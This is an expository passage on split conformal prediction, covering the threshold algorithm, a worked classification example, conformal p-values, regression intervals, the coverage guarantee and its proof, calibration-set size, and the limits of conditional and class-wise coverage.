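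Papadopoulos and colleagues compared the width of their split intervals with published results for two full versions. The data were house values between 5,000 and 50,000 dollars. Compared with the stronger full version, the split method had a wider median interval at the 90% level (9,500 dollars against 7,500) but a narrower one at the 99% level (15,600 against 18,800). Its intervals were narrower on average than the other full version's at every level tested. The methods also differed in other ways, so this comparison shows that the loss from splitting can be small but does not isolate it.

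Split conformal prediction is the clear choice for a large network that is already trained. Full conformal prediction would require retraining the network for every candidate label, which is impractical. The split method can use the existing network and needs only labelled examples for calibration, and a few hundred are often available. Methods such as cross-conformal prediction are a compromise between the two, fitting several models so that every example is used for both training and calibration.

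### The split algorithm

Let p_y(x) be the softmax probability that a classifier gives to class y for input x. The basic version of the algorithm uses one minus this probability as the nonconformity score:

1. Fix the trained classifier.
2. Set aside n labelled examples that it has not seen, (X₁, Y₁), …, (X_n, Y_n).
3. Score the true label of each one: s_i = 1 − p_{Y_i}(X_i).
4. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest as the conformal threshold q, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉.
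5. For a new input x, return every label that scores at or below the threshold:

S(x) = {y : 1 − p_y(x) ≤ q} = {y : p_y(x) ≥ 1 − q}

Step 3 uses only the probability of the true class, whether or not the classifier ranked that class first. If the classifier gives 0.45 to a wrong class and 0.35 to the true one, the score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65.

The n + 1 in step 4 counts the new example along with the calibration examples. If all n + 1 examples are exchangeable, the new example's score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, and the next section derives the coverage guarantee from this. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates show that the threshold is also the lowest one that covers at least a share (1 − α)(1 + 1/n) of the calibration examples. For a target of 90%, this share is 94.7% with 19 examples and 90.09% with 1,000. The excess over 90% makes up for the limited number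 of calibration examples.

The algorithm uses only the order of the scores. Replacing 1 − p with −p or −ln p would change the scores and the threshold but not the order, so the prediction sets would be the same. The probabilities therefore don't have to match observed frequencies.

The calibration examples have to be new to the model. In one exercise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, an analyst tries two models on the calibration set, keeps the one with the lower error, and uses the threshold computed from the same examples. The guarantee no longer holds, because the choice favours a model that happens to do well on those examples. Similarly, an analyst who fits a temperature before the conformal step should use separate examples to fit it.

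### A worked example

Suppose the calibration set has n = 19 examples and the error level is α = 0.10. Then k = ⌈20 × 0.90⌉ = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. The sorted scores are:

0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.13, 0.16, 0.20, 0.24, 0.29, 0.35, 0.41, 0.48, 0.55, 0.63, **0.72**, 0.88

The threshold is 0.72, so a label enters the set if its probability is at least 0.28. The three outputs from the first section give these results:

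| Output | Probabilities | Scores | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.10, 0.94, 0.97, 0.99 | first class |
| B | 0.45, 0.35, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.55, 0.65, 0.85, 0.95 | first and second class |
| C | 0.27, 0.26, 0.24, 0.23 | 0.73, 0.74, 0.76, 0.77 | empty |

The summing rule in the first section gave sets of one, three and four classes for the same outputs. The conformal rule instead compares each class's probability with a cutoff learned from the calibration set.

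The safest way to compute the threshold in software is to sort the scores and pick the one with the required rank. The Python code in Angelopoulos and Bates instead uses NumPy's quantile function at level k/n and rounds up to the next score. NumPy spaces the levels from 0 for the smallest score to 1 for the largest, so level 18/19 falls between the 18th and 19th scores here, and the function returns 0.88 rather than 0.72. The sets still have the promised coverage but are larger than necessary. With thousands of calibration examples, a shift of one rank makes little difference.

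A different error level selects a different score from the same list:

| α | Rank k | Threshold | Lowest probability admitted | Set sizes for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0.20 | 16 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 0.10 | 18 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 1, 2, 0 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1, 3, 4 |
| 0.04 | 20 | none | 0 | 4, 4, 4 |

In the last row, the threshold would be the 20th smallest of 19 scores, which does not exist. By convention, it is set to infinity, so every label enters the set for every input. This happens whenever α is below 1/(n+1), here 0.05. The sets always contain the true class, so the coverage guarantee holds, but they provide no information. Avoiding this requires at least 9 calibration examples for a target of 90%, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

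Using only the minimum number of calibration examples is risky. With exactly 19 examples and a target of 95%, the threshold is the largest score, so a single odd or mislabelled example can determine the threshold for every prediction set. Angelopoulos and Bates use about 500 calibration examples in their introductory example.

### Empty sets

The set for output C is empty because none of the four classes reaches a probability of 0.28. The true class had a probability below 0.28 for only one of the 19 calibration examples. An empty set is certain to miss the true class, which may well be one of the four, but the guarantee allows the sets to miss it in up to a share α of cases.

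Whether a set is empty depends on the classifier's general performance as well as on the input. Suppose a more accurate classifier had an 18th smallest score of 0.05. Only labels with a probability of at least 0.95 would enter the set, and even output A would produce an empty set. If a classifier's first choice is right 97% of the time, returning only that label for every input would give 97% coverage, above a target of 90%. The threshold rule brings coverage down towards 90% by returning an empty set for the inputs with the lowest confidence.

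In *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, Gammerman and Vovk (2008) tested a predictor that kept learning as it worked through about 9,300 handwritten digits, with a target coverage of 97.5%. Once it had stopped returning sets with several labels, it occasionally returned empty ones.

Gammerman and Vovk treat an empty set as a warning that the input is unusual. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) adds that empty sets provide information about the other inputs. If α is 0.20 and 20% of the sets are empty, the empty sets account for about all the expected misses, so most of the remaining sets should contain the true class.

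However, an empty set does not show whether an input is unusual or ambiguous. As *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016) points out, the inputs with empty sets include those for which several classes really are about equally probable. Output C could be such a case. Its four scores are so close together that its set goes from no labels to all four when α falls from 0.10 to 0.05. An empty set therefore does not indicate less uncertainty than a set with one label.

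The usual repair is to put the most probable label into any empty set. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024), which applies conformal prediction to object detection, does this and notes that the guarantee still holds, since adding a label cannot remove the true one. For output C, the repaired set contains only the first class, which has a probability of 0.27. The set for output A also contains one label, but that label has a probability of 0.90. A system that uses set size to decide which inputs a person should review should therefore record which sets were empty before the repair.

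### Conformal p-values

The same sets can be built without a threshold, by giving each candidate label a conformal p-value. If the label has score s_y, its p-value is

p-value(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least s_y) / (n + 1)

The prediction set contains every label whose p-value is above α. A small p-value for a label y means that few calibration examples fitted their true labels as badly as the new input fits y. This is evidence against the hypothesis that the new input, paired with y, is exchangeable with the calibration examples.

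Both rules give the same sets. Suppose the p-value of y is at most α, so the p-value rule excludes y. Then at least (1 − α)(n + 1) calibration scores are below s_y. This count is a whole number, so it is at least k, and s_y is above the threshold, which is the k-th smallest score. The same steps in reverse show that any class with a score above the threshold has a p-value of at most α. For example, the third class of output B has a score of 0.85. Only one calibration score, 0.88, is at least that large, so the p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. This is not above α = 0.10, so the p-value rule excludes the class, as the threshold rule did.

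P-values have the advantage of giving the prediction sets for every error level at once. Gammerman and Vovk describe a patient with acute abdominal pain and nine possible diagnoses. The p-value was 80.56% for dyspepsia (indigestion), 5.72% for cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) and less than 3% for each of the others. At a target coverage of 90%, the set contains only dyspepsia, which was the correct diagnosis. At 95% it also contains cholecystitis, and at 99% it contains five diagnoses.

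The 80.56% is not the probability that the patient has dyspepsia. P-values for different labels come from separate comparisons and need not sum to one. They sum to 0.55 for output B and 0.40 for output C.

Gammerman and Vovk summarise the p-values for an input with two numbers. The "credibility" is the largest p-value, and the "confidence" is one minus the second largest. This confidence is a different quantity from softmax confidence. For the running examples, the values are:

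| Output | P-values | One minus second largest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The last column shows that none of the labels for C fits well, so C is not a safer prediction than B, although it would seem so from the third column alone. The same problem occurred with one of the handwritten digits in their study, a 6 that the predictor took for a 4 with a confidence of 98.93% but a credibility of only 1.43%. They advise trusting a prediction only if its confidence is close to 100% and its credibility is not low, for example not below 5%.

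### Intervals for numerical predictions

The method also works for regression, where the answer is a number. Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the split version for this purpose. If f(x) is the model's prediction for input x, the simplest nonconformity score is the absolute residual, the distance between the prediction and the true value:

s_i = |Y_i − f(X_i)|

The threshold q is again the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest calibration score. There are infinitely many candidate answers, but the computer need not try them, because the values within a distance q of the prediction form an interval:

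S(x) = [f(x) − q, f(x) + q]

Suppose a model predicts house values and the 18th smallest of 19 residuals is 6,000 dollars. At a target of 90%, a house with a predicted value of 22,000 dollars gets the interval from 16,000 to 28,000, and one with a predicted value of 45,000 gets the interval from 39,000 to 51,000. Such an interval is never empty, unlike a set of classes, because the predicted value has a score of zero and is always included.

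Papadopoulos and colleagues tested these intervals on the house values described above. In each of 100 random splits, they used 382 houses to fit the model, 99 for calibration and 25 for testing. With 99 calibration examples, targets of 90%, 95% and 99% correspond exactly to the 90th, 95th and 99th smallest residuals. For one of their three models, the results were:

| Target | Intervals containing the true value | Median width (dollars) |
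|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93.6% | 9,600 |
| 95% | 97.4% | 12,600 |
| 99% | 99.3% | 16,100 |

Within each split, all intervals at a given target have the same width, 2q, because the threshold is a single number and the score is not adjusted for how hard a house is to value. An ordinary house, whose value the model can predict closely, gets as wide an interval as an unusual one. The width therefore reflects the size of the model's errors across the calibration set, but it cannot be used to identify the least certain predictions. For the width to vary between inputs, the score has to include an estimate of the likely error for each input.

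## The coverage guarantee and why it holds

A theorem bounds the coverage of split conformal prediction from both sides. Let (X₁, Y₁), …, (X_n, Y_n) be the calibration examples and (X_{n+1}, Y_{n+1}) a new one whose label nobody knows yet. If these n + 1 examples are exchangeable and the analyst fixed the nonconformity score without using any of them, then

P(Y_{n+1} ∈ S(X_{n+1})) ≥ 1 − α

If the scores are also certain to be distinct, then

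P(Y_{n+1} ∈ S(X_{n+1})) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1)

With a target of 90% and 1,000 calibration examples, coverage is between 90% and 90.1%. The upper bound means the method cannot meet its target by covering far more than 90% of cases.

### A proof by counting ranks

The proof that Angelopoulos and Bates give takes five steps:

1. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when that label's score, s_{n+1}, is at most the conformal threshold q.
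2. The same fixed formula turns each example into a score, so exchangeable examples have exchangeable scores.
3. Sort all n + 1 scores. Since reordering the examples changes nothing, s_{n+1} is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks.
4. The threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score. The new score is at or below it exactly when its rank among all n + 1 scores is k or lower.
5. This is true of k of the n + 1 ranks, so the coverage is k/(n + 1).

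Since k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, it is at least that number and less than one above it. Dividing by n + 1 gives both bounds. In the worked example with 19 calibration scores, k was 18, so the coverage is 18/20, or exactly 90%.

In *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification*, Dewolf (2024) checks step 3 by counting. The n + 1 scores have (n+1)! equally likely orders, and the new score has any given rank in n! of them, so the probability of each rank is n!/(n+1)! = 1/(n+1).

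Ties can only raise the coverage, because a label that ties with the threshold enters the set. Suppose a program rounds probabilities to two decimals and gives the true class 1.00 for 97% of inputs. These inputs all have a score of 0. With a large calibration set and a target of 90%, the threshold is then almost certainly 0, and the coverage is 97%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n+1) plus the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score. Adding a little random noise to the scores breaks the ties and restores the bound of 1/(n+1).

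The proof also shows why the rank formula contains n + 1. With 10 calibration examples, the lowest threshold that covers 90% of them is the 9th smallest score, which gives coverage of only 9/11, or 82%. The conformal rule uses the 10th smallest, which gives 10/11, or 91%. The rule in effect counts the new example as a miss in advance. The 9th smallest score leaves one calibration example above it, so adding the new example makes 2 misses in 11, too many for an error level of 10%. With 1,000 examples the correction is small, raising coverage from 89.9% to 90.0%.

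### Where the assumptions enter

Step 3 of the proof requires exchangeability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a finite collection. If a collection of labelled photographs is shuffled and split into calibration and test examples, the examples are exchangeable even if many show the same street. But if the calibration photographs are from last year and the new ones are from this year, a new score is not guaranteed to be equally likely to take every rank. New scores may tend to be higher, in which case coverage falls below the target.

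The other assumption is that the scoring formula does not depend on the calibration examples or the new one. The training data don't have to resemble either. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, the calibration and new examples only need to be exchangeable given the training data. A hospital can therefore take a network trained elsewhere, calibrate it on its own patients, and have the guarantee for further patients from the same population.

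The proof does not assume that the model is accurate. A poor model leads to larger sets, but they still contain the true class as often as guaranteed, because the model is just as poor on the calibration examples.

The guarantee holds even for scores that ignore the input. Suppose a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 as the score for each pair of input and label. With 19 calibration examples and a target of 90%, every label, right or wrong, has an 18/20 chance of entering the set, so the coverage is exactly 90%. The average set contains 3.6 labels when there are four classes, and 900 with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. These sets are valid but useless, because whether a label is included has nothing to do with the input. Small sets with the same coverage require a good model and a good score.

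Statisticians call the guarantee "distribution-free" because it holds for any distribution of the data. It also holds for any model and any number of calibration examples. This is unusual. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that even nonparametric methods, which avoid assuming a particular family of distributions, commonly require the distribution to be smooth. Many other guarantees are also only approximate and become more accurate as the sample grows.

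The guarantee is distribution-free in the sense that it holds for any distribution, as long as past and future examples share it. It may not hold if the distribution changes, or for a particular input or group.

### The coverage of one calibration set

The probability in the theorem averages over draws of the calibration set as well as over new examples. But an analyst usually draws one calibration set, computes one threshold and uses it for thousands of inputs. Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, stresses that the guarantee applies to a predictor that has not yet been calibrated. Once the threshold is set, the coverage is a fixed number that may be above or below the target.

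Its distribution is known exactly if the examples are independent draws from one distribution and the scores are continuous. Replace each score with its percentile, the share of all true-label scores in the population that are at or below it. The percentiles of the n calibration scores then behave like n independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The coverage is the percentile of the threshold, so it is the k-th smallest of these n numbers. Such a quantity follows the distribution

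Beta(k, n + 1 − k), with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉

Its mean is k/(n+1), as in the theorem, and its standard deviation is close to √(α(1−α)/(n+2)). With ties, coverage tends to be higher than under this distribution. For a target of 90%, the distribution gives:

| Calibration examples | Rank k | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance of coverage below 90% | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
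| 19 | 18 | 0.065 | 42% | 20% |
| 100 | 91 | 0.030 | 45% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 0.009 | 48% | under 0.001% |

A larger calibration set makes coverage less likely to fall far below the target, but the chance that it falls at least slightly below stays close to one half, because the average coverage is so close to the target. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) likewise notes that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of the Beta distribution, while the lower tail determines how often an analyst draws a calibration set that gives low coverage.

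Because all inputs share one threshold, misses on different inputs are also correlated. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derives this correlation by counting ranks. After m new examples, of which c were covered, the chance that the next one is covered is (k + c)/(n + 1 + m). With n = 19 calibration examples and k = 18, the first prediction set contains the true label with probability 18/20, or 90%. The probability for the second set rises to 19/21, or 90.5%, if the first set contains the true label, and falls to 18/21, or 85.7%, if it doesn't, because a miss is evidence that the threshold is too low.

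Marques's argument also shows that the Beta distribution describes long-run coverage for any infinite exchangeable sequence, even if its examples are not independent. Exchangeability alone does not guarantee this for a finite collection. Suppose a known collection has n + 1 examples, and n of them, chosen at random, form the calibration set. The calibration set then determines the remaining example, so coverage given that set is either 0 or 1. Averaged over the random choice of calibration set, coverage is still at least 1 − α.

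### How many calibration examples to use

Marques used the Beta distribution to calculate the smallest calibration set that keeps long-run coverage close to the target. For a target of 90% and a 95% chance of success, the sizes are:

| Coverage within | Calibration examples needed |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 14 |
| 5 percentage points | 128 |
| 1 percentage point | 3,448 |
| 0.5 percentage points | 13,821 |

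Halving the tolerance takes about four times as many calibration examples once the tolerance is small. These numbers do not depend on the model, the number of classes or the kind of data. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 examples for most purposes, which typically puts coverage between 88% and 92%. With a few dozen examples, the guarantee still holds on average, but the coverage from a single calibration may not be close to 90%.

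### A guarantee for most calibration sets

An analyst who can't accept an even chance of falling short can ask for more: coverage of at least 1 − α with probability at least 1 − δ over draws of the calibration set. Vovk (2018), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, a paper first published in 2012, shows that split conformal prediction achieves this if it runs at a smaller error level:

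α′ = α − √(−ln δ / (2n))

The examples must be independent draws from one distribution. Suppose α = 0.10, δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000. The correction is √(−ln 0.05 / 2,000) = 0.0387, so the method has to run at α′ = 0.10 − 0.0387 = 0.0613. The rank is ⌈1,001 × 0.9387⌉ = 940, so the threshold is the 940th smallest score instead of the 901st.

This formula is simple but cautious, because it relies on a general inequality for sums of random variables. Vovk also gives an exact condition based on the binomial distribution. Coverage falls below 90% only if at most n − k calibration scores lie in the top 10% of the population's scores. The number of scores in that top tenth is binomial, with n trials and probability 0.10. The analyst therefore picks the smallest k for which the chance of at most n − k such scores is 5% or less. Here that is 916:

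| Rule | Rank of the threshold | Average coverage | Chance of coverage below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal threshold | 901 | 90.0% | 48% |
| Vovk's exact condition | 916 | 91.5% | just under 5% |
| Vovk's simple formula | 940 | 93.9% | under 0.01% |

The exact condition is the better choice because it meets the same requirement with a lower threshold, and so gives smaller sets. It also needs less data. For these values of α and δ, the simple formula needs at least 150 examples, because α′ would be negative with fewer. The exact condition needs only 29, and the ordinary guarantee 9. With 29 examples and the largest score as the threshold, coverage falls below 90% with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%.

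### Testing coverage

We can test the guarantee by counting how often the prediction sets contain the true label in a separate test set. The result varies because both the calibration set and the test set are finite. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) combines these two sources of variation. For a given calibration set, the number of covered test examples is binomial. The probability of coverage varies between calibration sets and follows the Beta distribution, so the overall count follows a Beta-binomial distribution.

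With 1,000 calibration examples and a target of 90%, the standard deviation of the measured coverage is 3.1 percentage points for 100 test examples, 1.3 for 1,000 and 1.0 for 10,000. A measured coverage of 88% on 1,000 test examples is about one and a half standard deviations below the target, so it does not indicate a fault.

Dewolf simulated the effect of ignoring the test set's size when checking coverage. For a linear regression model, Dewolf drew 100 calibration sets of each size from 1 to 500 and checked how often the measured coverage fell within the central 90% range of the Beta distribution. It did so 89.3% of the time with 10,000 test examples, close to the expected 90%, but only 81.0% of the time with 500 test examples and 74.9% when the test set was the same size as the calibration set.

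For a more sensitive test, Angelopoulos and Bates advise shuffling the labelled examples, splitting them into calibration and test sets, and measuring coverage, at least 100 times. This takes little compute because the scores don't change between splits and can be stored. With a 90% target and 1,000 examples in each set, the average coverage over 100 splits has a standard deviation of about 0.13 percentage points, so an average of 89% would point to an error in the code.

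However, this procedure can test only the code. Shuffling makes the calibration and test examples exchangeable whatever their origin, so average coverage would be about 90% even if the older and newer examples had nothing in common. To check whether the guarantee will hold in use, an analyst has to calibrate on older examples and test on newer ones, without shuffling. Boman argues that papers comparing scores on exchangeable data need not report coverage as a measure of quality, because any departure from the target can come only from chance or a bug, and set size is more informative.

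### Reusing the calibration set

An analyst can use one threshold for any number of new inputs, and the guarantee holds for each of them. It may not hold if the analyst also uses the calibration examples to choose the model, score or error level.

Suppose ten regression models have errors with the same distribution, independent from one model to the next. An analyst uses the same 100 calibration examples to compute a threshold for each, with a target of 90%, and keeps the model with the narrowest intervals. Since the models are equally good, their thresholds differ only by chance, and the analyst has picked the lowest. A model chosen in advance would have an average coverage of 90.1%, but this one has about 85%, or about 88.5% with 1,000 calibration examples. Models trained on the same data usually make similar errors, so the drop in coverage is often smaller in practice.

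In terms of the proof, the scores are no longer exchangeable. The labels of the calibration examples influenced the choice of model, while the label of the new example did not. Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, report a lower bound from earlier work by Yang and Kuchibhotla for a choice among M models, with independent examples:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − [√(½ ln 2M) + 1/3]/√n + (1 − α)/n

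For ten models and a target of 90%, this lower bound on coverage is 85% with 1,000 calibration examples and 75% with 100. The bound is pessimistic, since even for a single model, where there is no choice to make, it is 87% with 1,000 examples although the coverage is really 90%. But it shows that the possible loss of coverage grows slowly with the number of models and shrinks as the calibration set grows. Using several thousand examples to choose between two models reduces coverage very little, but using a few hundred to search through thousands of settings can reduce it substantially.

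The simplest remedy is to choose the model on one part of the held-out data and compute the threshold on the rest. This restores the guarantee but leaves fewer examples for each purpose. Liang and colleagues avoid the split by borrowing from full conformal prediction. They include the new input when choosing the model, so all n + 1 examples play the same role in the choice. Their method gave narrower sets than the existing methods in simulations and on real data. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) allows a different model for each input and recalibrates after the choice, provided the selection rule does not depend on the calibration data.

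Fitting the score to calibration cases can reduce coverage far more than choosing among a few models. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) analyses systems that filter cases in several stages and may reuse calibration cases from one stage to the next. Reuse can be safe if the scores stay fixed, depending on how the system selects the cases that go on to the next stage. But a score fitted to u of the calibration cases can give all of them unusually low values, so that they fill the lowest u ranks. If the other f cases are fresh, the score with rank r overall is only the (r − u)-th smallest of the fresh ones, and the worst-case coverage is (r − u)/(f + 1). With 100 cases and a target of 90%, r is 91. If half of the cases are reused, coverage can drop to 41/51, or 80%. If all of them are reused, coverage has no lower limit above zero.

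The error level α also has to be fixed in advance. If an analyst aims for 95% coverage, finds the sets too large and settles for 90%, the choice of α depends on the data, and *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) points out that the guarantee no longer holds. The paper proposes estimating the whole distribution of scores with a margin of error that holds at every level at once. The analyst can then look at the set sizes before choosing α, but the threshold is more cautious.

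## What the guarantee does not promise for one input or group

Suppose 80% of a classifier's inputs are easy, and their prediction sets always contain the true class. The other 20% are hard, and their sets contain it only half the time. Marginal coverage is 0.80 × 100% + 0.20 × 50% = 90%, so the classifier meets a 90% target. But 90% understates coverage for the easy inputs and greatly overstates it for the hard ones.

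The guarantee allows even larger gaps. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who offers each patient a 95% interval for the effect of a blood-pressure drug. The intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they make up no more than 5% of patients and the intervals for older patients are right often enough to compensate. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that has memorised 90% of the cases in a population and learned nothing that helps with the rest. It can reach 90% coverage by covering only the memorised cases.

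Large gaps also occur in practice. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) ran split conformal prediction with a 90% target on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Overall coverage was 89.8%, but it was 99.2% for flamingos and only 50.8% for water jugs. All 1,000 classes shared one threshold, and about half of the water jugs scored above it because the network gave their true class too low a probability.

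### What the 90% refers to

A 90% guarantee means that split conformal prediction produces sets containing the answer about 90% of the time over many repetitions, not that a particular set has a 90% chance of containing it. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, found this misreading in applied research, where some papers describe the method as giving "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty. They compare it to a well-known misreading of confidence intervals, in which researchers apply the 95% to one particular interval rather than to the procedure over many repetitions.

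Output C in the worked example shows that the misreading is wrong. At a target of 90%, its set was empty, so the probability that it contained the true class was zero. At 95%, its set included all four classes, which made that probability 100%.

For many images, it is unclear what a probability for a single input would mean. Ding and colleagues point out that the label of a dog photograph is always "dog", so the label is not random once the photograph is known. After calibration, the prediction set for that photograph either contains "dog" or does not. The 90% is a reasonable estimate for someone who knows only that the photograph comes from the same population as the calibration examples, but it may stop being reasonable once that person sees the photograph or its prediction set.

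### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every input

Users would often prefer a guarantee of conditional coverage for each input x:

P(Y ∈ S(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x

Vovk and, in 2014, Lei and Wasserman proved that no useful method can guarantee coverage of at least 1 − α for each input under every possible distribution. If a method does guarantee this, and the chance of seeing the same input twice is zero, then its prediction set includes each label with probability at least 1 − α, whether or not the label is plausible. At a target of 90%, the sets are at least as large on average as sets built from random scores that ignore the input. In regression, the prediction set has infinite length with probability at least 90%.

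Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof, which goes as follows for n labelled examples:

1. Take any distribution P in which inputs never repeat. Pick one input x and any label y, however absurd.
2. Define a second distribution P′. With a tiny probability ε it produces the pair (x, y), and otherwise it produces a draw from P.
3. Under P′, the input x always has the label y. The method must cover x under every distribution, including P′, so its set for x must contain y with probability at least 1 − α.
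4. The chance that n draws from P′ include the special pair is at most nε. With n = 1,000 and ε equal to one in a million, this is 0.1%. Without that pair, the data look just like data from P.
5. The method therefore behaves almost identically under P and P′. Under P, its set for x must contain y with probability at least 1 − α − nε. Since ε can be as small as we like, this probability is at least 1 − α.

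The same argument applies to every other label. Because the data contain no examples of this exact input, its label could be an exception to the pattern among similar inputs. A method that has to allow for every such exception can't reliably exclude any label.

The theorem's conclusion holds for every distribution P without repeated inputs, so it rules out a method that gives small sets on well-behaved data and large ones only on strange data. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the same kind of limit differently, by rewriting conditional coverage as marginal coverage over a different class of distributions and then applying results about statistical tests.

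The condition about repeated inputs is essential. If the input is a form with only six possible combinations of answers, each combination appears many times in a large calibration set and can have its own threshold. An exact repeat of a digital photograph is possible, because the number of possible pixel values is finite, but it is so improbable that the proof applies almost unchanged.

The theorem concerns guarantees made without assumptions about the distribution, so a method can still have nearly equal coverage across inputs on a particular data set. Barber and colleagues note that some methods approach conditional coverage as the sample grows if the distribution is smooth, and nonconformity scores that adapt to each input can also reduce differences in coverage between inputs.

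### Covering every large group is also too much to ask

Barber and colleagues examined a weaker requirement, coverage of at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to meet it is to run the ordinary method at error level αδ. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.10, this means marginal coverage of 99.5%. At most 0.5% of all inputs are then misses, so even if every miss falls in the same tenth of the population, coverage there is still at least 95%.

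They proved that, when inputs do not repeat, essentially no method can meet the weaker requirement with shorter intervals than this crude solution. For example, suppose the true value is always the model's prediction plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. An interval of width 3.9 then has 95% coverage for every input. But a method that guarantees the weaker requirement for all distributions must produce intervals with an average width of at least 5.6 on these data, the width needed for 99.5% coverage.

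A guarantee for every group would have to hold even for groups that nobody would think of. If inputs never repeat, one such group could consist of exactly those inputs whose true values lie far from the prediction, and an interval of plausible values would miss all of them. To get useful intervals, the analyst has to choose a limited collection of groups, such as age bands or patients who resemble a given patient.

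### Separate thresholds for classes and groups

The simplest way to guarantee coverage within groups is to give each group its own threshold, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. The analyst divides the calibration examples into groups that do not overlap and applies the rank formula within each one. A new input gets the threshold of its group. If all the examples are exchangeable, those within a group are exchangeable too, so the proof from the previous section applies to each group separately. The analyst can use the training data to choose the groups, but not the calibration data.

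If the analyst in the opening example can tell easy inputs from hard ones in advance, using a separate threshold for each group brings coverage close to 90% in both. The sets for hard inputs grow, those for easy inputs shrink, and marginal coverage stays at about 90%.

When groups are defined by the true class, the group of a new input is unknown, so the procedure instead compares each candidate label's score with the threshold for that class. Suppose the class thresholds are 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.50. The scores for output B are 0.55, 0.65, 0.85 and 0.95, so its set contains the first three classes. With the shared threshold of 0.72, it contained only the first two. The third class is now included because examples that belong to it often have high scores, which raises its threshold.

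Vovk tested class-wise thresholds on 4,601 messages, each either spam or ordinary email. In each of eight random splits, 999 messages served for calibration and 1,000 for testing, with a target coverage of 95%. The average results were:

| | One threshold | One threshold per class |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among email | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Misses among spam | 9.1% | 5.2% |
| Misses overall | 5.8% | 5.1% |
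| Sets with both labels | 0.4% | 1.2% |

Class-wise thresholds almost equalised the two miss rates, and few sets became larger. This was a favourable case because there were only two classes, each with several hundred calibration examples. Equal coverage across classes does not ensure equal coverage across other features. With the single threshold, the miss rate was 6.7% for messages with few dollar signs and 2.9% for those with many. Equalising these rates as well requires groups defined by both class and dollar signs, which leaves fewer examples in each group.

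### The cost of 1,000 classes

When each class has its own threshold, a 90% coverage target requires at least 9 calibration examples per class. If a class has fewer, its label is included in every prediction set. With 1,000 equally common classes, that is at least 9,000 examples in total.

The minimum is not enough for reliable coverage in each class. Ding and colleagues give the example of a class with 10 calibration examples. Its coverage after calibration follows the distribution Beta(10, 1), so the chance that it is below 80% is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. With 1,000 such classes, about 107 of them would have coverage below 80%, even though the guarantee holds for each class on average over calibration sets. The same calculation for larger calibration sets gives:

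| Examples per class | Total examples | Classes expected below 85% | Classes expected below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 197 | 107 |
| 50 | 50,000 | 112 | 18 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 55 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

With 1,000 classes, the analyst needs 1,000 calibration examples per class, or one million in total, to make coverage in every class as precise as marginal coverage is with 1,000 examples. Vovk recommends at least about 100 examples in a typical class, which means at least about 100,000 in total.

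Unequal class sizes further increase the number of labelled examples needed. If a class makes up one in 10,000 inputs, a random sample needs about 90,000 examples to include 9 from that class. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, warn that rare diseases and combinations of patient attributes can make separate calibration sets impractical. They add that so much labelled data might be better used to improve the classifier.

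Ding and colleagues reduce the number of examples needed from each class by sharing thresholds among similar classes. They use part of the calibration data to summarise how each class's scores are distributed, and then cluster classes with similar summaries. They use the rest to compute one threshold per cluster. With 40 examples per class, half of them used for clustering, 1,000 classes split into ten equal clusters would leave 2,000 examples for each threshold. Classes with too few examples for clustering get a threshold based on all classes together.

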